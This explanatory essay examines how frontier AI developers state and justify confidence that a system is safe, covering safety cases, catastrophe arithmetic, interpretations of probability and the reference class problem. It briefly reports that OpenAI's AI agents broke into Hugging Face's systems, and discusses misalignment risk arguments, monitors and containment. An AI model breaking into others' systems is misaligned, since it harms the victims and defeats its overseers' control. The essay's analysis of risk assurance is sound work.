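# Stating and checking confidence that a frontier AI system is safe

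## What developers say when they say a system is safe

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, train them. People use them to write software, do research and operate computers, but the same abilities can do harm. Some systems can already help with cyberattacks, and developers test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or could itself act against the wishes of the people running it. So before a company deploys a new system, it usually makes some statement about how safe the system is.

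Developers who say a system is safe seldom give a number. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take the time it needed to be confident that its systems would remain safe and under human control. A listener cannot tell from this promise how much confidence would be enough or exactly what Amodei would be confident of.

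The decision is usually whether to deploy the system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, which includes use by a company's own staff as well as the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research inside sealed-off computing environments, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment, with a safety review before each step. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities, the company must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model at the "High" level before deploying it. A model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

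### The safety case

Buhl and colleagues define a safety case as an organised argument that leads from evidence to the conclusion that a system is safe enough to use under stated conditions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds that the argument must be defensible. Engineers in energy, petrochemicals and transport adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, assurance had mostly meant following design rules, and critics objected that the rules did not encourage anyone to assess the safety of the whole system. A safety case instead presumes that the system is unsafe until somebody has argued convincingly that it is safe.

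*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence is material such as test results, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The top-level claim is the overall conclusion, and sub-claims support it. In an example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), the top-level claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", supported by two sub-claims. The first is that the system would not make attackers who use conventional methods more effective in any realistic setting, even with its safeguards removed. The second is that the system poses no risk of novel kinds of attack. This is an inability argument, because it rests on what the system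 cannot do. If the system could do the damage, its developer would have to argue instead that safeguards control it or that it can be trusted.

A safety case also applies only within a stated scope. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and tooling, plus a limited amount of further training. Once changes to the system exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

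Normally the developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. The review can be limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed one of Anthropic's risk arguments for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. Critics have long complained that safety cases can create a false sense of assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

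### Three quantities in one sentence

The top-level claim is worded as a yes-or-no matter, but whether a risk is "unacceptable" depends on a quantity. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues call a risk unacceptable if the system has a probability of 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The figure is only an illustration, but it shows how much a speaker has to specify (a harm, a period, a probability) before "safe enough" means anything definite, and even then the claim can be false.

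A developer who says "we are confident it is safe" could therefore have in mind any of the following:

- the **failure rate**, which is the probability that a single use of the system produces the harmful behaviour in question;
- the **probability of at least one catastrophe** over the whole deployment, across all users and all uses;
- the **confidence** that the safety claim itself is true, meaning a degree of belief. (Statisticians use "confidence level" for something else, namely how often a procedure for computing bounds would be right over many repetitions.)

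The number of uses connects the failure rate to the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose that each use has the same small chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, and that the uses are independent. The probability of at least one catastrophe in *n* uses is then

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose the probability *p* that a single use causes a catastrophe is one in a billion. Over a thousand uses, the probability of a catastrophe is about one in a million. Over a billion uses, it is about 63 per cent. To keep it under one in ten million per year with a billion uses a year, *p* would have to be about 10⁻¹⁶. Not every failure ends in catastrophe. If only one harmful output in ten thousand does, *p* is the failure rate divided by ten thousand. Real uses are also not independent, since a person who finds a way past the safeguards will use it again and tell others. Even with these qualifications, the arithmetic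 shows that "it almost never fails" does not imply "it will not cause a disaster".

Barrett and colleagues use a weather forecast to explain how confidence in the claim differs from the claim itself. A forecaster predicts that tomorrow will be sunny all day. If one in twenty of her past forecasts of this kind was wrong, and her record is a fair guide to her future performance, she can say she is 95 per cent confident in the forecast. Barrett and colleagues treat the 95 per cent as a property of the forecasting process and the reasons behind the forecast, rather than of the forecast itself.

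The example would be clearer with a number in the forecast as well. If she predicts a 70 per cent chance of rain, the 70 per cent is inside the claim, and how far to trust her figure is a further question. Likewise a developer can claim that the probability of a catastrophe is below one in ten million a year, and be 95 per cent confident of that claim. (The forecaster, unlike the developer, has a long run of past days from which to take her 95 per cent.)

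How do the two numbers combine? Barrett and colleagues write the overall belief that a deployed system will be safe as a function of both, but leave the function open. The law of total probability supplies one. Let *c* be the confidence that the claim is true, *a* the probability of a catastrophe if it is true, and *b* the probability of a catastrophe if it is false. The overall probability of a catastrophe is then

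*ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*

If *c* = 0.95, *a* = 10⁻⁷ per year and *b* is one in a thousand, the result is about 5 in 100,000 per year. That is roughly five hundred times the figure in the claim, and almost all of it comes from the 5 per cent chance that the claim is false. A very low risk figure in a claim is therefore of little use to a decision-maker unless confidence in the claim is also very high, or things would go tolerably well even if the claim were false.

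A bolder safety claim is not necessarily more reassuring, because the developer may be less confident in it. Barrett and colleagues note that a developer can claim its system poses no cyber risk, but will probably have to settle for lower confidence. It could instead make a weaker claim, that the probability of damage above a stated sum or death toll is no more than some percentage, and perhaps hold that with more confidence. Car and aircraft manufacturers can also use engineering standards that specify how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no such standard, so each developer has to decide for itself how much is enough.

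### The forms that statements take

Anthropic gives its overall verdict in words. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a September 2026 model, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) as "low". This is a rating of the probability of a catastrophe, given without a figure or a period. To support it, Anthropic refers to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which sets out an argument in eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that severe and pervasive misalignment, of a kind Anthropic has not detected, is "very unlikely". A given model either has such misalignment or does not, so "very unlikely" can only express how sure Anthropic is, which is a different quantity from the probability of a catastrophe. Claim 6 is that catastrophic harm from undetected pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". This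 bears on *b* in the formula above, which is how badly things would go if Claim 3 were wrong. Anthropic deserves credit for addressing this, but readers have to guess what numbers the words stand for. The guess matters because the four sub-claims behind "very unlikely" are graded only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and how strongly they support it together depends on how independent they are.

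A second common claim is that a model has not reached a capability threshold. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern making known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern novel ones. This statement includes none of the three quantities, and Anthropic does not state how confident it is in the classification. Concluding that the probability of catastrophe is low also requires the premise that systems below the threshold are safe enough. Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must argue for that premise rather than take it from the developer's own policy. It also helps to know where the threshold is. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed in November 2026 that a later Anthropic model did not trigger CB-2, but complained that nobody outside could tell what higher score would have done so.

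A developer that says "We cannot rule it out" is saying that it lacks enough confidence that its model is below a capability threshold. OpenAI took this position in August 2026 on Astra, a model then in development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company had preliminary evidence that Astra "may" meet the Critical threshold for cyber capability. The public learned only that OpenAI was not confident enough that Astra was below the threshold. A developer with a 2 per cent doubt could use the same words as one with a 60 per cent doubt.

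Although this admission was vague, it led OpenAI to extend live monitoring to all use of Astra with software tools. OpenAI was also dealing with an incident in July, when its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because of both the admission and the incident, OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success) on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller runs.

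The statements so far are absolute claims, which describe a system by itself. A marginal claim compares a system with a baseline, usually an earlier model. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 across the chemical and biological tests. It also reports that the new model's failure rate was about the same as Claude Opus 5's or lower on every test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. Some of Anthropic's comparisons are unfavourable. When tested as an agent without the released product's extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated.

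Marginal claims are easier to support, because developers can run the same test on both models, and the test's flaws affect both results. But "no worse than the last one" implies "safe" only if the last one was safe. Lee and colleagues point out that the baselines for AI systems are often people or older systems that nobody formally certified. Small increases in risk also compound. If each of ten successive releases raises a risk by 10 per cent, the tenth carries about 2.6 times the original risk, even though the developer can truthfully describe each release as close to its predecessor.

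Numerical bounds are rare. No frontier developer appears to have published an upper bound on the probability that its system causes a catastrophe; the one-in-ten-million figure comes from researchers illustrating a format. The closest statement in Anthropic's card is a bound on a capability, that the company's internal measures do not show a sustained doubling of the pace of AI development attributable to AI. This concerns none of the three quantities directly, though it is relevant to an argument about the probability of a catastrophe. Unlike a rating of "low", it can be compared with someone else's number. thezvi reports that by November METR had estimated a speed-up inside Anthropic of about 1.9 times, and potentially up to 3. The estimate concerned a different internal model, so it does not refute Anthropic's September statement, but thezvi used it to dispute Anthropic's decision that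 the newer Mythos 5.2 had not triggered the relevant threshold.

### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

None of these statements is a safety case, though each could serve as a claim inside one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, describes how the company plans to work towards them. OpenAI argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and that ideally this documentation would rise to the level of a safety case. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star", but concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. OpenAI was still preparing the framework that would codify this approach.

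The guidelines ask for evidence on how training shapes the model's behaviour, how well the computing environment contains the model, and how reliably monitors catch misbehaviour. The review procedure is more unusual. 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, that a colleague must write a dissent identifying flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and that the training team must answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security hole, threatens to invalidate the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause the training runs that depend on it.

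The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude both internal and external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A safety case that follows them could at most support the claim that it is safe to continue training. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomed the list but doubted that doing everything on it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

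OpenAI has since changed its wording. In its post of 18 November on managing risk, the company says that it has "introduced new processes such as safety cases" and that these give it greater confidence to move forward. Introducing a process is still some way from completing an argument to the standard of aviation or nuclear power, which OpenAI had seven weeks earlier called hard to reach.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then proposed industry-wide standards. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set capability threshold. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the thresholds. They favour setting them using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, alongside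 other evaluations. OpenAI published its own models' perplexity scores but computed them with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

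## What a probability means for a decision taken once

Suppose a developer published the claim that a deployment had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe. The deployment happens only once, and if it ends without a catastrophe, that outcome fits a chance of 1 in 10 nearly as well as it fits 1 in 1,000. What would make the developer's claim true?

The mathematics of probability does not settle what a probability means. Andrey Kolmogorov's axioms of 1933 require that no probability is negative, that a certain outcome has probability 1, and that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up. With these rules one can calculate some probabilities from others, but the rules do not supply the probabilities the calculation starts from. Alan Hájek's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), a survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes three broad concepts: a physical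 feature of the world, a person's degree of confidence, and the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis. Hájek expects all three to remain in use, so nobody has to choose one for every purpose. But the developer's sentence means something different under each, and different evidence bears on it.

### Harmful answers have a frequency, a catastrophe does not

On the simplest physical account, a probability is a proportion. In *The Logic of Chance*, Venn discussed the proportions of boys and girls among births and concluded that probability "is nothing but that proportion". A developer can count harmful answers in the same way. If monitors find 20 harmful answers in ten million uses, the frequency is two per million, and people can repeat the count even if they disagree about other things.

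In his 1940 address *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, Richard von Mises set out a stricter theory. He defined probability only within a "kollektiv", an endless sequence of observations in which the frequency of each result approaches a limit. One of his examples is a large group of healthy 40-year-old men, each recorded as one if he reaches his 41st birthday and zero if he dies first. He defended using endless sequences, which don't exist in reality, by pointing out that geometry also relies on infinite straight lines that nobody has observed.

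A kollektiv must also be random. If someone picks out entries by a rule that depends only on earlier entries, the frequency among the chosen entries must stay the same. In a casino, this means no gambling system works. The uses of an AI system would probably fail this condition because they are not independent. Harmful answers are likely to be more frequent than average just after another harmful answer. If so, "two per million" correctly summarizes past uses but is not a probability in von Mises's sense, and it may be a poor guide to the next use.

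Von Mises denied that a single event has any probability by itself. He refused to apply the theory to the question of whether Napoleon was a historical person or a solar myth, because the question concerns an isolated fact. He accepted that people may call such things probable in ordinary speech, just as they use the word "energy" in senses physicists don't intend. The developer's sentence has no mathematical meaning by his standard. Under a frequency theory that counts only actual cases, "1 in 1,000" will be false whatever happens, because this deployment is the only member of its class and the frequency of catastrophe in that class will be either 0 or 1.

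A deployment may therefore consist of a billion uses, with a measurable frequency of harmful answers, but it is also a single event that either includes a catastrophe or does not. Getting from that frequency to the probability of a catastrophe requires knowing what share of harmful answers lead to one, and counting this model's answers cannot establish that share before a catastrophe has happened.

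Whether the probability can be read as how often the deployment would end badly if it were repeated endlessly depends on what stays the same between repetitions. The developer who was 95 per cent confident of its safety claim had an overall figure of about 5 in 100,000 per year. If the same model went through the same year repeatedly, the frequency of catastrophe would settle near one in ten million if the claim is true, or near one in a thousand if it is false. The overall figure is an average over these two possible states of the model, only one of which is actual, so it cannot be the frequency with which this model causes catastrophes.

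### A tendency in the situation

In 1957 Karl Popper proposed that a probability is a propensity, the tendency of a repeatable experimental set-up to produce an outcome with a certain long-run frequency. He wanted to make sense of statements about single events in physics, such as "the probability that this radium atom decays in 1,600 years is 1/2". By 1990 he had dropped the reference to frequency and treated propensities as properties of a whole physical situation.

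Popper's later view gives the developer's sentence a clear meaning. The sentence means that the model, its safeguards, its users and its attackers together have a tendency of strength 1 in 1,000 to produce a catastrophe, regardless of what anyone believes. But the philosopher Donald Gillies objects that statements about single-case propensities cannot be tested. A deployment is an example, because its one outcome gives almost no evidence of how strong the tendency is, and a second deployment would be a different situation with its own tendency.

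Propensities also have a direction, from cause to effect. Paul Humphreys pointed out in 1985 that a sick patient may have a propensity to test positive, but it makes no sense to say that a positive result has a propensity to have come from a sick patient. Much reasoning about AI safety goes from effect to cause. A misaligned model may have some propensity to pass a safety test, but a reviewer wants to know how probable it is that a model that passed is misaligned. That probability is not a propensity, because the model already is or is not misaligned.

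### The support that evidence gives

John Maynard Keynes held in 1921 that probability is an objective relation between propositions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*. On Keynes's view, the developer's sentence means that the available evidence supports the prediction of a catastrophe to degree 1 in 1,000. This view suits a safety case fairly well, because a reviewer could accept every test result and still object that the results support a higher probability of catastrophe.

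Rudolf Carnap tried to show how to calculate such degrees of support. Suppose each of three objects may or may not have some property F, so that the number with F can be zero, one, two or three. The method Carnap favoured in 1950 gives each of these totals a probability of 1/4, shared equally among the arrangements that produce it. The probability that the third object has F then starts at 1/2. The probability that the first and third both have it is 1/4 (all three do) plus 1/12 (only those two do), which is 1/3. The method allows an observer to learn from experience, because finding that the first object has F raises the probability for the third to 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3.

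But infinitely many other weightings would allow this too. Carnap defended his choice as simple and natural, and later replaced it with a family of methods that differ in how quickly they respond to evidence. Frank Ramsey had already doubted that the logical relations Keynes proposed existed, because he could not perceive them and people who claimed to perceive them disagreed. Ramsey added that any decision about which logical relations justify which degrees of belief "would be arbitrary" (quoted in Patrick Suppes, *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*).

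### A hundred earlier releases, or one, or none

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is the best-known attempt to derive a probability for the next case from a record of earlier ones. If something has happened on all of *N* occasions, the rule makes the probability that it happens on the next occasion

(*N* + 1) / (*N* + 2)

The rule follows from assuming that *q*, the unknown chance that a release passes without catastrophe, is initially equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For a given *q*, the chance of *N* safe releases in a row is *q*ᴺ, which averages 1/(*N* + 1). The chance of *N* + 1 safe releases in a row is *q*ᴺ⁺¹, which averages 1/(*N* + 2). Dividing the second average by the first gives Laplace's formula, (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2).

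For a new model, the rule's result depends on which earlier releases count as comparable. If all earlier frontier releases count, and there have been 100 without a catastrophe, the probability that the next one ends in catastrophe is 1/102, or about 1 per cent. If only releases with a certain dangerous ability count, and just one of the 100 had it, the probability is 1/3. If the new model can do something no earlier model could, and only models with that ability count, there are no comparable releases and the probability is 1/2. All three figures come from the same history, yet the highest is 51 times the lowest. To reach 1 in 1,000, the developer would need 998 comparable releases without a catastrophe.

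The result also depends on what we count as a trial. Suppose each release involves a billion uses. We could treat each use as a trial, start by assuming that every value for the chance of a safe use is equally likely, and calculate the probability that the next billion uses are all safe. The last column of this table shows that probability, calculated by the same averaging.

| Earlier releases in the class, all without catastrophe | Probability of catastrophe next time, counting releases | The same, counting uses |
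|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/102 | about 1/101 |
| 1 | 1/3 | about 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/2 | almost 1 |

The choice of unit hardly matters when there are a hundred past releases to count, but when the reference class is empty it changes the probability of disaster from one half to nearly one. The same difficulty arises in Bertrand's paradox, which Hájek's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. Half the cubes have sides shorter than six inches if all side lengths are equally likely, but only an eighth do if all volumes are equally likely. Someone who knows nothing else about the factory has no reason to prefer either assumption.

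Carnap's later formulas show that even a fixed class and a fixed unit leave the answer open. His parameter λ works like a number of imaginary earlier cases, divided equally between the possible outcomes. After *s* releases without catastrophe, and with two possible outcomes, the probability of catastrophe next time is

(λ/2) / (*s* + λ)

Setting λ to 2 gives Laplace's rule. With 100 releases, λ = 10 gives 1/22, and λ = 0.2 gives 1/1,002. A developer could therefore get its figure of 1 in 1,000 from 100 earlier releases by choosing a small enough λ, without breaking any law of logic.

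### The reference class problem

A reference class is the set of comparable cases that someone uses to assign a probability to a new case. Hájek uses his own chance of living to 80 as an example. He is a man, a non-smoker, and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname. The proportion of people who reach 80 presumably differs between these groups, so it is unclear which proportion is his probability.

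Von Mises argued that because a person belongs to many classes, no individual has a probability of dying. Broad (1937) noticed that this argument conflates two points. The first is that on von Mises's definition, it is meaningless to ask for the probability that Mr Smith, aged 40, will survive the year, even if he belongs to only one class. The second is that Mr Smith is equally an Englishman, an English human being and a European human being, and the survival statistics differ for each class. This second difficulty remains for people who reject von Mises's definition and are happy to give Mr Smith, or a deployment, a probability.

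Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that each of the main interpretations of probability faces a version of the reference class problem. A propensity theorist who appeals to repeatable conditions must specify which conditions stay the same. Followers of Keynes or Carnap must choose which evidence to include and how to describe it, and followers of Laplace must choose how to divide up the possibilities. Someone who treats probability as mere degree of belief can ignore reference classes but has no guidance on what to believe. If she decides that her beliefs should follow frequencies, she must choose which frequencies. Hájek calls the accounts that avoid the problem "no-theory" theories, because they leave it obscure why anyone should let probability guide their decisions.

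Hájek himself proposes treating conditional probability as basic. A release can then have one probability of catastrophe given that it is a frontier release, and another given that it is the first release of a model with a new ability, without contradiction. This removes the puzzle about which figure is the "real" probability. Hájek concedes that someone who has to act still needs to know which conditional probability to act on.

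A common response is to use the narrowest class that fits everything known about the case. But a model has so many distinguishing features that its narrowest class contains only itself. Broader classes contain more data, but the data are less relevant. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem when one makes many individual predictions at once. This could help a developer predict which of a million conversations will go wrong, but the same tools cannot solve the problem for an individual case such as the catastrophe.

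In a similar dispute in medicine, Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors should treat a patient's probability of recovery as a degree of belief about that patient. Devanesan (2023) replies in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that this misses the real difficulty, which is deciding what objective considerations the doctor's judgement should be based on.

When choosing a reference class for a model with new capabilities, a better test than general similarity is whether the thing that kept the earlier releases safe is still present. Any two releases are alike in some respects and different in others. If none of the hundred earlier models could have carried out a serious cyberattack, their record is almost irrelevant to a new model that can. But if ten of them had the ability, people tried to misuse it, and the safeguards held, those ten are relevant to a new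 model with similar safeguards and similar attackers. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of 1/12 that the new model will cause a disaster of that kind.

The choice of reference class then has to be justified by an argument about causes before any cases are counted. People can dispute that argument to support the conclusion they want, since they can always find a new feature that excludes every past case, or widen the class until it includes every software release. A developer can limit its own freedom to do this by choosing the class before calculating the probability, or by publishing the figures for several classes and explaining why it prefers one.

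### Belief as a willingness to bet

Ramsey, in 1926, and later Bruno de Finetti treated probability as a person's degree of belief, called a credence when expressed as a number between 0 and 1. On this reading, the developer's sentence describes how sure the developer is. This makes sense even for an unrepeatable event, since people can be more or less sure that it will happen. A decision taken once seems to need this subjective side of probability, which Venn had dismissed as "a mere appendage of the objective".

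De Finetti defined your credence in an event as the price at which you would be willing either to buy or to sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs. A manager who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 would regard £1 as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1,000 if a catastrophe happens.

This definition leads to the Dutch book argument, which aims to show that a rational person's credences obey the axioms of probability. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money however things turn out. Suppose that the manager gives these credences:

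- 2 in 1,000 that the deployment's first catastrophe will be a cyberattack;
- 3 in 1,000 that it will be a biological attack;
- 1 in 1,000 that it will be either of the two.

A bettor can buy from the manager a ticket on "either" for £1, and sell the manager a cyberattack ticket for £2 and a biological ticket for £3. Each ticket pays £1,000 if the first catastrophe is of a kind it covers. If the first catastrophe is of either kind, the manager pays £1,000 on the "either" ticket and collects £1,000 on one of the other two. Otherwise no ticket pays. The manager loses £4 in every case. John Kemeny proved the converse in 1955: nobody can make a Dutch book against a person whose credences obey the axioms.

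The argument holds even if nobody is offering bets. Ramsey objected that people with inconsistent credences would choose differently depending on how the options were presented, which he called absurd. A reviewer can apply the same idea to a safety case by checking that the probabilities of mutually exclusive disasters add up to the total the developer claims.

Bets are a poor way to measure how probable someone thinks a catastrophe is, because the catastrophe may prevent the winner from being paid. Hájek mentions a man in Britain who bet that the world would end at the solar eclipse of August 1999. He stood to win a million pounds, which he could hardly have collected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* explains that the price of a bet reflects the probability that the event both happens and leaves the winner able to be paid. For human extinction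 this probability is zero, so the bet is worthless to a person however likely they think extinction is.

People could bet on a smaller catastrophe, such as an event with at least 1,000 deaths, but they would need an agreed deadline and someone to rule on whether the model had caused the deaths. Nobody could collect on a bet after extinction, so the worried person might instead take £1,000 now and repay more later if humanity survives. At a credence of 1 in 1,000, however, the fair repayment before interest is only about £1,001, and ordinary interest on the loan would be much larger than the extra £1.

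Comparing a catastrophe with a lottery can measure a manager's credence without a bet that someone would have to pay after the end of the world. The manager considers whether the deployment is more likely to end in catastrophe than ticket number 1 is to win a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets. If the two seem equally likely, the manager's credence in catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. If the catastrophe seems more likely, the manager compares it with the chance that ticket 1 or ticket 2 wins, and keeps adding tickets until the two seem equally likely.

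The manager should compare only how likely the events are, because preferences between bets on them can mislead. Suppose the catastrophe is extinction and the manager's credence in it is exactly 1 in 1,000. One offer pays a prize if the deployment avoids extinction, and the other pays the same prize unless ticket 1 wins. Each pays out with probability 0.999. But the lottery prize is useless if everyone is dead, so the chance of a useful prize from the lottery is only about 0.998. The manager should therefore prefer the first offer, despite thinking extinction exactly as likely as a win for ticket 1. Ramsey saw the general problem, and his method of measuring belief began with propositions whose truth the person does not care about for its own sake, such as the result of a coin toss.

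So the lottery comparison gives meaning to a credence about catastrophe without requiring a bet to be settled. The method does not ensure that the manager answers honestly. The manager may also be unable to tell whether the catastrophe is more likely than winning with one ticket, or with twenty. A range may then describe the belief better than a single number.

### From known chances to credence

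David Lewis proposed a link between beliefs and physical chances in 1980, which he called the Principal Principle. In simplified form it is

*C*(*A* | *ch*(*A*) = *x*) = *x*

Here *C* is a rational person's credence before any inquiry, *ch*(*A*) is the physical chance of the event *A*, and the vertical bar means "given that". Given that the chance of *A* is *x*, credence in *A* should also be *x*. If all you know about a coin toss is that the chance of heads is 1/2, you should be as confident of heads as of tails.

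Lewis made an exception for evidence that bears on the outcome but not on the chance. Someone who has already seen the coin land heads should not keep a credence of 1/2 in heads. Similarly, suppose long observation shows that two uses of an AI system per million produce a harmful answer. If you know nothing about the user, two in a million is a sensible credence that a given use will produce one. It is no longer sensible once you learn that the user got past the safeguards five minutes ago.

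The principle still applies when the chance is unknown. A person can divide her credence among the possible values of the chance and take the weighted average. The figure of 5 in 100,000 is an average of this kind. It makes sense as a credence, but it could not be a frequency or a propensity of the model. The principle does not explain where the 95 per cent confidence behind the figure came from.

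Under a related principle, people should match their credences to observed frequencies rather than to chances, which are harder to find out. Hájek notes that the frequencies must come from "some suitable reference class". For a catastrophe from a new kind of model, people disagree about which class is suitable.

### What a board can do with a credence

Decision-makers can combine a credence with the stakes even if the deployment is not one of a series. Suppose that holding a model back has a value of 0, a successful deployment has a value of 1, and the board judges a catastrophe to be 999 times as bad as success is good. On the usual theory of rational choice, which weights each outcome's value by its probability, the board breaks even when the credence in catastrophe is exactly 1 in 1,000. If the board considers the catastrophe a thousand times worse than that, the break-even credence falls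 to about one in a million, and a developer's sincere credence of 1 in 1,000 becomes a reason not to deploy.

The credence reading also lets the board demand consistency, both among the figures people give on one day and between those figures and the ones they give after new evidence. But it does not supply a starting credence. De Finetti and other permissive subjectivists ask only that people's credences obey the probability axioms and that they update them by the standard rule. Hájek points out that a person can meet both conditions while being certain that some particular sentence rules the universe. One director can put the probability of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 2, and both can be perfectly consistent.

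*Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay about published probabilities of AI wiping out humanity, makes this objection forcefully. It argues that such numbers can be checked only for internal consistency, because there is no date when they will be settled and no series of similar events to correct them against. It favors researchers making claims that can fail, such as a prediction that a certain kind of training will make models deceptive.

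A credence about a single event can be more or less accurate once the outcome is known. If a catastrophe happens, the person who said 1 in 10 had given it a hundred times the probability that the person who said 1 in 1,000 had, but this evidence arrives too late to help. If there is no catastrophe, the outcome favours the lower figure only slightly, because the person who said 1 in 1,000 had given that outcome a probability of 0.999 and the other person had given it 0.9.

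Testable predictions can also constrain a credence before the event. Suppose a manager's low probability of catastrophe depends on the safeguards holding, and she agreed beforehand that a break-in by outside testers would make a catastrophe much more likely. If the testers then break in, she cannot consistently keep her probability. But another manager who started with a different view of what a break-in would mean may be able to keep his.

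The essay suggests that institutions can manage without a headline number, as governments do when they prepare for pandemics, by funding several approaches, setting thresholds for observable harm and preferring reversible steps. A board can do all of this, but it still has to decide whether to deploy. If it weighs outcomes by their probability and goes ahead, it is treating the probability of catastrophe as lower than its break-even figure, even if nobody states a number.

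Ramsey thought we could judge the habits by which people form opinions, as well as whether those opinions are consistent. If someone always infers that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome, the best degree of belief for that habit to produce is generally the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Later writers developed this idea into calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. This works well for toadstools because there are many of them. To apply it to a developer's judgement that a new kind of model will not cause a catastrophe, we first have to assign that judgement to a class of similar ones, and people can disagree about the class, as they do about classes of releases.

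## Whether a developer's stated confidence is a belief

A degree of belief has to belong to someone, but the safety statements that reach the public come from companies, and the people inside a company may disagree about how dangerous a model is. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that it "currently" believed the risk of catastrophic outcomes from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, to be "very low but not negligible". The sentence is worded as a belief. Whether it is one depends on what Anthropic was doing in publishing it, and on whether a company can believe anything at all.

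### Four things the statement could be

A developer's statement of confidence may be what it appears to be, a report of what someone believes. Such a report can be accurate even if the risk is high, just as someone who says he expects rain can describe his expectation correctly even if the day stays dry. The report is mistaken if nobody holds the belief, perhaps because the drafter misunderstood the safety team, and it is insincere if the drafter knew that nobody held it.

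Or Anthropic may be asserting that the risk itself is very low. Critics can then object by showing that the evidence supports a higher probability, without knowing what anyone at Anthropic believes. An assertion is insincere if the speaker does not believe it, even if it is true. Error and insincerity can be hard to tell apart from outside. The original version of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its model Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, described an "achievable path" so broadly that readers could take it to mean a path to making AI reliably safe. Three days later Anthropic narrowed the claim to the alignment failures it had identified in that one model. If its staff had believed the narrow claim all along, the first version was a drafting error, but it looked the same as an exaggeration.

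A safety statement can also record that the company met one of its own standards, for example that a model stayed below a capability threshold. The record is correct if staff ran the prescribed checks and the results met the standard. It can be correct even if everyone involved thinks the model is dangerous, because the standard may be a bad one. The statement is insincere if the company certifies a check that nobody ran, or changes the standard after seeing the result. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi expects leading developers to change a threshold, or find some other way to ignore it, when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

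Records can also mislead by leaving out exceptions. Anthropic's February report listed real-time classifiers (programs that block dangerous answers) among its protections against chemical and biological weapons, with exemptions for users the company had vetted. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's August report disclosed that contractors had used its models without these classifiers from May 2025 until April 2026. Anyone who inferred from the February report that the classifiers covered contractors was wrong, whatever Anthropic's managers believed about the risk.

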